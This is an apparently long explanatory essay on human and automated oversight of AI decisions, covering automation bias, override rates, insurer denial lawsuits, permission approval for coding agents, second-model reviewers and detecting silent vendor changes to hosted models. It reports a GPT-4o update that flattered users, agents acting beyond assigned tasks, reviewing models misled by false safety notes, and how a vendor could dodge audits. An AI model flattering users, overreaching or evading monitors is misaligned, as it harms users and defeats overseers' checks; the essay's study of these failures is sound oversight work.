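Teaching people about automation bias itself worked better. Students who learned what errors of omission and commission are, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as the other students, possibly because only a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where it can remind them of what they had learned.

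A warning may work better if it points to a particular output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 doctors trained in using AI. Each doctor had six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted serious errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers derived the rating by averaging the outputs of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw neither (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

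This is the most promising of the remedies for busy staff because it shows them where to focus. But the trial tested both cues together, so the effect of each is unknown. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes. A green light on a shared error would give the doctor one more reason to accept it. The deployer would need to measure how often that happens before relying on the lights.

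### When people reject good advice

Wrong advice can mislead people even if they do not think it comes from a machine. In an earlier experiment led by Susanne Gaube, humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that inaccurate advice lowered accuracy regardless of its label. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion, and replacing the system with a colleague would not remove it.

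*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that found no sign of automation bias. The trial compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers took this as evidence that doctors were not directly adopting the chatbot's output. That is reassuring, but the trial did not plant errors, so it provides little evidence of what those doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

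People can also lose accuracy by trusting a system too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 without, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model mostly failed to benefit from its better answers. The same problem appeared in the CORA study, where doctors kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong.

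A reviewer who follows a good system is not necessarily biased. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding aim of oversight as appropriate reliance, which means correcting wrong outputs and leaving right ones alone. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases. If a reviewer corrects four of the five errors but also wrongly overrides six correct outputs, the number of correct decisions falls from 95 to 93. Her work may still be worthwhile if the four errors would have killed someone and the six unnecessary changes each led only to a blood test.

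## Human review as an organisation's safeguard

Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to draft a decision letter for each of its 2,000 daily claims, and assures claimants that a person checks every letter. At 30 seconds per letter, the checks take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day. If 2 per cent of the letters are wrong and the reviewers catch 40 per cent of those, they stop 16 of the 40 wrong letters each day and approve the other 24.

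The check is worth having, since without it all 40 would go out. But in 30 seconds a reviewer can only read a letter, not compare it with the claim file. Five minutes would be enough for both, but checking 2,000 letters a day would then take 167 hours, or about 28 people working six hours each. That is well over half of the 43 caseworkers the office moved to other work after buying its scoring tool.

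With the original 17 hours, reviewers could instead spend five minutes on each of 200 letters. If errors are equally common in all kinds of letter, those 200 contain only four of the day's 40 errors, so reviewers would stop at most that many instead of 16. The office would gain from this only if it could pick letters that are more likely to be wrong or more harmful when wrong, such as refusals.

### What a reviewer needs

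A reviewer needs the claim file as well as enough time, because a letter can be clear and consistent and still state the wrong income. She has to know the rules well enough to recognise a wrong calculation, and she needs the authority to stop a letter without being penalised for it. If the office counts how many letters each caseworker clears, one who spends 20 minutes investigating a suspicious letter falls 40 letters behind her colleagues.

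Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a log of 2,000 approvals a day isn't enough to show that oversight works, because it records only that people clicked to approve. The office would also have to show that fewer claimants received wrong letters.

### What a low override rate means

Organisations often cite the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, as evidence about a system or its reviewers. It depends on both:

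override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs wrongly overridden

Suppose reviewers at the benefits office override 16 letters a day, or 0.8 per cent, and never override a correct one. Very different situations would produce the same figure.

| Wrong letters per day | Share that reviewers catch | Letters overridden | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
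| 16 | 100% | 16 | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 |
| 160 | 10% | 16 | 144 |

The vendor could cite the 0.8 per cent as proof that its model is accurate, and the director could cite it as proof that staff are checking. Both claims would hold in the top row but not in the bottom one. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may be correcting a bad system or making a good one worse. To tell which row it is in, the office needs to know how many errors there were to catch. It could, for example, recheck a random sample of approved letters against the files or plant known errors.

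### Insurers' claim denials

Lawsuits against two US health insurers are partly about what a doctor's approval has to involve. Cigna uses a process called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") that compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna's policies do not cover. A Cigna doctor then signs the denial. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

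Patients sued Cigna, alleging in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that its doctors signed off denials in batches. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information, and would reverse a denial on appeal if they received evidence of medical need.

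Cigna's defence is partly convincing, because comparing two codes with a written policy doesn't take long. But a doctor who has little more information than the software used can add little to its result. If the diagnosis code is incomplete, she can't tell, and the patient has to appeal. The plaintiffs also argue that California law requires a licensed physician to decide whether care is medically necessary.

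In March 2025 the court dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the benefits themselves but let some plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and under California's unfair competition law. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people. Whether the doctors' reviews were adequate is still undecided.

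The other case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealthcare, alleging that it used the tool to deny necessary care despite a "90% error rate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions, and that the suit has no merit.

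The 90 per cent figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so the true error rate is probably below 90 per cent, but the lack of appeals is not evidence that the other denials were correct. The newsletter also describes a federal investigation which found that insurers reversed 97 per cent of appealed denials processed by naviHealth. The figure for appealed denials of skilled nursing care was about 95 per cent, so a high reversal rate may reflect this kind of denial more than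 the tool.

The most telling allegation about human review concerns naviHealth's staff. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day projection, that is about five hours. The target may have applied to an average over many patients, which would leave room for exceptions, but each exception would still count against the employee who made it.

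In February 2025 a judge allowed the families' contract claims to proceed. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it built nH Predict and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors. The case was moving towards class certification over the summer. Humana, another insurer that naviHealth served, faces a similar suit.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

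In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. Of the 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

An agency can get round a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The policies that call for "meaningful" oversight do not define it. People with discretion to override a system can correct it, but they often use that discretion badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

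Green's more serious criticism is that these policies legitimise flawed tools. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, said its tool to help screen reports of child neglect and abuse had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff could use their own discretion. If reviewers can't catch the errors, such statements create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies escape responsibility.

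He would instead require an agency to justify a tool in writing before adopting it and to include evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could use the tool only after a public review approves it.

The evidence is more mixed than Green concludes. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Even when overrides are poor on average, a system would not necessarily do better alone on unusual cases, which are a large part of the reason for having a reviewer.

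Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, agree that oversight can fail easily but think organisations can design it better. In their framework, checking individual outputs is only one layer. Somebody also looks for patterns across weeks of decisions and can have the system retrained or the task redesigned, while a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. At the benefits office, a reviewer might correct one wrong rent figure, and a colleague who reads a month of corrections might notice that most involve shared housing. Green criticises only human judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism does not apply to these other layers, which partly resemble his own proposal.

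The two works differ more on what to do when there is no evidence that oversight is effective. Green would not let the agency use the tool. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible. Green's rule is safer when a wrong decision is hard to reverse, but it could also keep out a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would assist.

To distinguish considered approvals from rubber stamps, Lumbroso (2026) suggests in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that every consequential decision be recorded with a condition that would have reversed it. A caseworker might record that she approved a refusal because the claimant's bank statement shows savings of £17,000, and that she would have stopped the letter if it had shown less than £16,000. A colleague can check that against the file and the rules. Lumbroso's examples, which come mostly from his own projects,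 illustrate the method but do not test it. Writing such notes would take more than 30 seconds, so the office might require them only for refusals.

### Reviewers who lose the skill

Even a well-designed review depends on skills that people keep through practice. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial processes in which designers automate most of the work and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator has the exhausting task of watching for rare failures and the difficult task of taking over when something goes badly wrong, but no longer does the routine work that would keep her skilled. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the training operators need.

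A 2025 medical study suggests that people can become worse at working without AI within months of its introduction. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared only procedures that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. It also did not show that patients do worse when the AI is on. But an organisation that plans to switch off a faulty system is relying on how well its staff perform without it.

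The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that better systems make this problem worse because they leave reviewers less to do. It recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot. The article has no new data on how much practice is enough. Caseworkers who joined the benefits office after the purchase may need this practice most, since some of them may never have decided a claim unaided.

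### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the human operator takes the blame in a way that protects the technology and the company behind it.

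In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also found that Uber's software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly and that the company supervised its safety drivers poorly.

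If a family loses its home because of one of the benefits office's 24 wrong letters, the log will contain the name of the caseworker who approved it. It probably won't record that she had 30 seconds to check the letter and no case file. A human check can therefore be useful to the vendor and the director, because the blame can fall on the caseworker, even if the check catches almost no errors.

### Agents that ask permission

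AI agents can ask for approval far more often than a tool that drafts letters. A coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer, may request permission before each command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The resulting override rate of 3 per cent is as ambiguous as the benefits office's, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, so they do not approve everything out of habit. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

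Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The participants were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful in ordinary work. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, though participants who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click through them from the start.

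In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

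In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About 48 per cent believed they read permission requests carefully, 21 per cent approved them by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

Careful reviewers can also lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

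The evidence for having users set rules in advance instead is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day in which seven of an agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned task. Some reviewed every action themselves, some reviewed only the doubtful actions that a model passed on to them, and others wrote standing rules. Salerno and colleagues report that the standing rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either alternative, and that people explicitly approved most of those actions when asked. The model had passed all seven to its users, so any that went ahead did so because users approved them.

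### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic addresses inattentive approval by having a second model, which it calls auto mode, review each action. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

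Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

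A reviewing model can also be too trusting, especially when another program reports that something is safe. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with 11 model configurations that looked for security flaws in code. The researchers gave the models notes from an analysis program and falsified some of them. When a note falsely marked a safety check as present, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer real flaws than with true notes about the same code. Accuracy never fell significantly when a note falsely marked a check as missing, because the models tended to look for it.

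One model disputed 80 per cent of false alarms but only 28 per cent of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79 per cent of false alarms and 76 per cent of false assurances, so it could usually detect a false assurance but often did not check. Telling it to be more sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying the claims in a separate step and showing it which ones had failed raised its accuracy with false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent. A second model improved from 78 to 84 per cent, which could be chance.

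The study covered only code in two programming languages, but its result is a reason for caution elsewhere. If the benefits office used a second model to check its letters, that model might be less likely to look at the payslip if the first system had added the note "income verified". The office could have the second model check the income against the payslip in a separate step.

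## How a hosted system changes while its name stays the same

Suppose the benefits office has tested the model that drafts its letters and the model that checks them, and is satisfied with the results. The vendor could alter either model that same evening, and the office would see no reason to repeat the test because the product name would be the same. A silent change is one that a vendor makes to a running system without renaming it or notifying the deployer.

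A model name is an address to which the office's software sends requests. Routing software passes each request to a server, possibly in one of several data centres with different chips. The server holds a copy of the weights, the numbers that training produced, which the vendor may have stored at lower precision to save money (quantisation). The vendor's instructions, filters and settings then apply, including settings for how long the model reasons and how randomly it picks words. Different teams can change each of these on different days. Vendors also try out changes on some customers first, so two offices that send the same claim at the same time may reach different systems.

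Buyers of ordinary software can deal with this with the help of a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file gives a different hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the program she examined, anyone with a copy can check in seconds whether it is the same program. The office can't do this for a hosted system because it has no copy of the system to hash.

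### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call the missing property referential stability. An identifier i, such as a model name, leads to a configuration s, which includes every layer that might materially affect the behaviour under test. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that the name reaches in circumstances c, such as a particular date, user and region. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if it always reaches the same configuration:

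r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A name can therefore refer to the same system throughout an afternoon but not throughout a year. C would have to include every claim for which the benefits office plans to rely on its January test.

A safety claim is "bound" if the name it uses for the system is stable in all the circumstances in which people will use the claim, and "unbound" if it is not. An unbound claim may still be true. Suppose the office tests its scoring tool in January and finds that it catches 90 of 100 wrong claims. A colleague repeats the test in March and finds that it catches 60. The January result may have been false, the colleague may have tested differently, or both results may be correct because the vendor changed the tool in February. If the tool's name were stable, the office could rule out a change and look for the mistake. As it is, the office can't tell which explanation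 is right, and it can't go back to the January system to find out.

Regulators have the same difficulty. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI released to fix the problem. A regulator could test Grok on a given day but could not show that other users were reaching the same system.

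### Up to 223 identifiers for one name

Ristea and Mavroudis also tested the most detailed vendor identifier they could find, OpenAI's system fingerprint. OpenAI attaches this code to responses from one of its older interfaces and says it identifies the configuration that handled the request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 responses under six model names. They sent the same prompt every time, from one account, with the randomness setting at zero, so nothing on their side could explain a change in the code.

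| Model | Date in the name | Share of responses with the commonest identifier (%) | Different identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 7.2 | 223 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 8.4 | 163 |
| GPT-4o | None | 10.4 | 137 |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 10.2 | 129 |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 14.8 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 18.8 | 37 |

Model names that include a date are supposed to refer to fixed versions, and developers choose them to avoid unexpected changes. But even with gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the most stable of the six, two responses picked at random would have different identifiers at least 81 per cent of the time, so an office that investigated every change of identifier would be investigating most of its requests.

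A changed code does not show that the model's behaviour changed, because the request may simply have gone to another group of chips that gives the same answers. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and it now marks the field as deprecated. Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes and did not test whether the answers got better or worse.

Other evidence suggests that behaviour can be steadier than the codes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 with a very sensitive test and detected no change. The two studies cover different months, so they do not contradict each other, but a model that returned 129 codes under one name in one spring may well have behaved consistently throughout. The survey shows only that OpenAI's customers could not use these codes to prove they were still using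 the system they had tested.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code, its coding agent, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In effect | Results of tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly less capable, much faster |
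| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | No loss of quality found |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because some users were waiting so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown a small loss of quality, which it accepted in exchange for faster responses, and it explained the change in a message in the product. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but enough users complained that the company changed the default back to high.

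Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. When a user came back after more than an hour, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Because of a bug, the software instead deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was doing, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

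The instruction to write less set Claude a limit of 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss in performance. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. On one test, scores were 3 per cent lower with the instruction in place. Anthropic withdrew it four days after release.

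The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked much like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Another researcher objected that the circulating benchmark results were hard to compare because they came from different sets of tests. Anthropic staff attributed the complaints to product choices, including the new default, and said the company does not weaken its models to cope with heavy demand.

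Anthropic's later account confirms the users' main complaint, that the product had got worse. But the earliest change it describes dates from 4 March, so if Laurenzo is right about a decline since January, something else must explain the first two months.

A developer using Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code could have met all three problems, while a business using the same model through the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, would have met none. Anthropic could truthfully have told both that the weights had not changed. A deployer that asks its vendor whether the model has changed may therefore get an accurate but unhelpful answer, and would do better to ask about each layer.

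### Server faults and a flattering update

The changes to Claude Code were deliberate, although one contained a bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier episode in which nobody meant to alter the model's answers. On 5 August 2025, routing software began sending 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. A routine adjustment on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August.

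These averages understate what some customers experienced, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same exchange tended to go there too. The share of misrouted requests also depended on where customers bought the model, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Organisations using Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time could therefore have had quite different experiences.

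Two more faults appeared in late August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other fault came from an attempt to repair a problem that sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August it replaced the workaround with what it believed was a proper fix, and this exposed a deeper bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips.

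Anthropic's tests missed much of this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules that protect customers also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, so they could not simply look at the bad answers.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong for a different reason, because the new model did what its training had rewarded. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished installing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April, and the model then began to flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly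 off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new one, and the new one with different instructions. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching the model a year earlier.

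Some silent changes happen without the vendor deciding to make them. Chauvin and colleagues note that the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions three times in 2025, and that xAI blamed two cases on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. A recent update suggests that such announcements help. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published these results itself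 but kept the model's name, and any test of GPT-6 Luna from mid-October was out of date by the end of the month.

In both of Anthropic's episodes, and in OpenAI's, the vendor released the change after its usual checks, and users' complaints helped expose the problem. These cases are public because the vendors chose to explain them, so they can't show how often a vendor changes something, notices a problem and says nothing.

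### Comparing samples of answers

A customer can look for changes without the vendor's help. But an unchanged language model can answer the same question in different ways, so the customer has to compare many earlier answers with many later ones.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this. Suppose the office saved ten continuations of each of 25 short texts in January and collects ten more of each in March. For any two continuations of the same text, a program counts the positions at which they have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. If the system has not changed, a January answer should match a March answer about as often as it matches another January answer. The test measures the difference:

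distance = average match within January + average match within March − 2 × average match between the months

If all three averages are 12, the distance is 0. If the average match between the months falls to 9, the distance is 6. To check whether chance could produce a distance that large, the program shuffles the answers between the two months many times and recalculates the distance each time. The office concludes that something changed if the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled distances.

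With ten answers per text, this method typically detected an altered model 77 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave different answers from Meta's published weights. As with OpenAI's codes, a difference does not necessarily mean that the service was worse. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

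The method is weaker when only some of the answers come from another system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mixed answers from a quantised model with answers from the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised model, the test did no better than chance. Asking the model what it is does not help either. Models could often name their family and developer, but fewer than 5 per cent of direct questions about size or precision got a reliable answer.

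Honest hosts also make substitution harder to detect, because they choose different settings and add their own instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, shows that older tests lose their power once the tester allows for these differences. With 200 requests, those tests never detected a host that answered one in ten with a cheaper model. The paper's own method scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that still stand out. It raised a false alarm in at most 7 per cent of audits of any ordinary honest service. It detected the one-in-ten substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but never detected it in one of the other three.

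A customer needs a copy of the model's weights to calculate those scores. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one paid answer per question, but it also requires the weights, because it compares that answer with many from a local copy. Both methods therefore suit a customer who rents an openly published model from a host, but not one who uses Claude or GPT, whose weights are secret. Customers of those services can only compare new answers with earlier ones, which shows whether the model has changed since then but not whether it was the right model to begin with.

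### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some vendors return the highest of these probabilities with the answer. Even a one-token answer then comes with far more information than its text alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x" every hour and ask for one token back. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, mostly because servers process several customers' requests together, so the researchers average them over a day and compare one day with the next.

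In the researchers' experiments, the method could detect a model that had received a single extra step of training. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for comparing samples. The researchers followed 189 services from 10 companies for a little over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 services from OpenAI. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

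However, only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a change of chip from a change of model, and it could miss a change that affects only the length of answers, because the first token may stay the same. A fault that affects few requests would also be hard to detect. Anthropic's API did not return probabilities when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. Even if it had, a monitor sending 24 requests a day would have encountered the original routing fault, which affected 0.8 per cent of requests, about once every five days, and averaging would have hidden it.

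Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place, and then turn the randomness setting, called the temperature, down as far as it goes. If one token's score is ahead by a gap g, the model picks it with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g/T))

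where T is the temperature. At a tie, g is 0 and each token comes up half the time. If a small alteration to the model creates a gap of 0.05, the leading token comes up 51 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it comes up 99 per cent of the time. A prompt that used to give two answers now gives one.

The monitor sends each of five such prompts three times. Even if a tie is unchanged, a prompt will return the same token all three times in one round out of four, but all five prompts will do so together only about once in a thousand rounds. At GPT-4.1 prices, this costs about $2 a year. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 services changed. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected the name of one Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many parameters. A customer who did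 not read the changelog would have kept sending requests to the old name and getting answers from the new model. About a fifth of services had no usable ties, and the method fails when a vendor hides the model's reasoning.

All of these tests depend on the vendor treating the test questions like any others. A dishonest vendor could recognise them and send only those to the original model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some of the questions secret and replacing them regularly. Ordinary questions are enough to detect changes by a vendor that is merely busy or careless. But a monitor on the API would have missed all three changes to Claude Code, because they were in the product around the model. An office therefore has to send its test questions through the same product its caseworkers use.

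### Proof from the hardware

Attestation would replace this statistical evidence with something closer to a hash. The vendor runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and its data even from the people who operate the machine. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the result. The customer's computer then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers this in a commercial product. The measurement covers the operating system, the software that runs the model and the software on the graphics chips, so a change to any of them changes the result.

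Cohere warns that the status page in its app is only a convenience and does not prove which environment handled a particular request. To get that proof, the customer has to run a program on its own side that checks every connection. A deployer that relies on the status page alone is still relying on a vendor assurance.

Attestation slows a vendor's system somewhat. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent in the amount of text a widely used Nvidia chip could produce. Cai and colleagues found a loss of less than 3 per cent when the chip was handling 64 requests at once, and about 15 per cent when it was handling only one. Purely mathematical methods don't need special hardware, but they are still far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites one that produces about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 300-token letter would take 25 minutes.

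Attestation still requires the customer to trust the chip maker, and it works only if the vendor sets it up. A matching measurement shows only that the software is the same, so attestation would have passed each faulty server in August 2025. Someone still has to examine what the measured software does. *Is private inference real yet?*, a set of checks on commercial services from May 2026, found one whose measured software gave its operator a way to log in. For the benefits office, the measurement would also have to include the vendor's instructions, filters and threshold.

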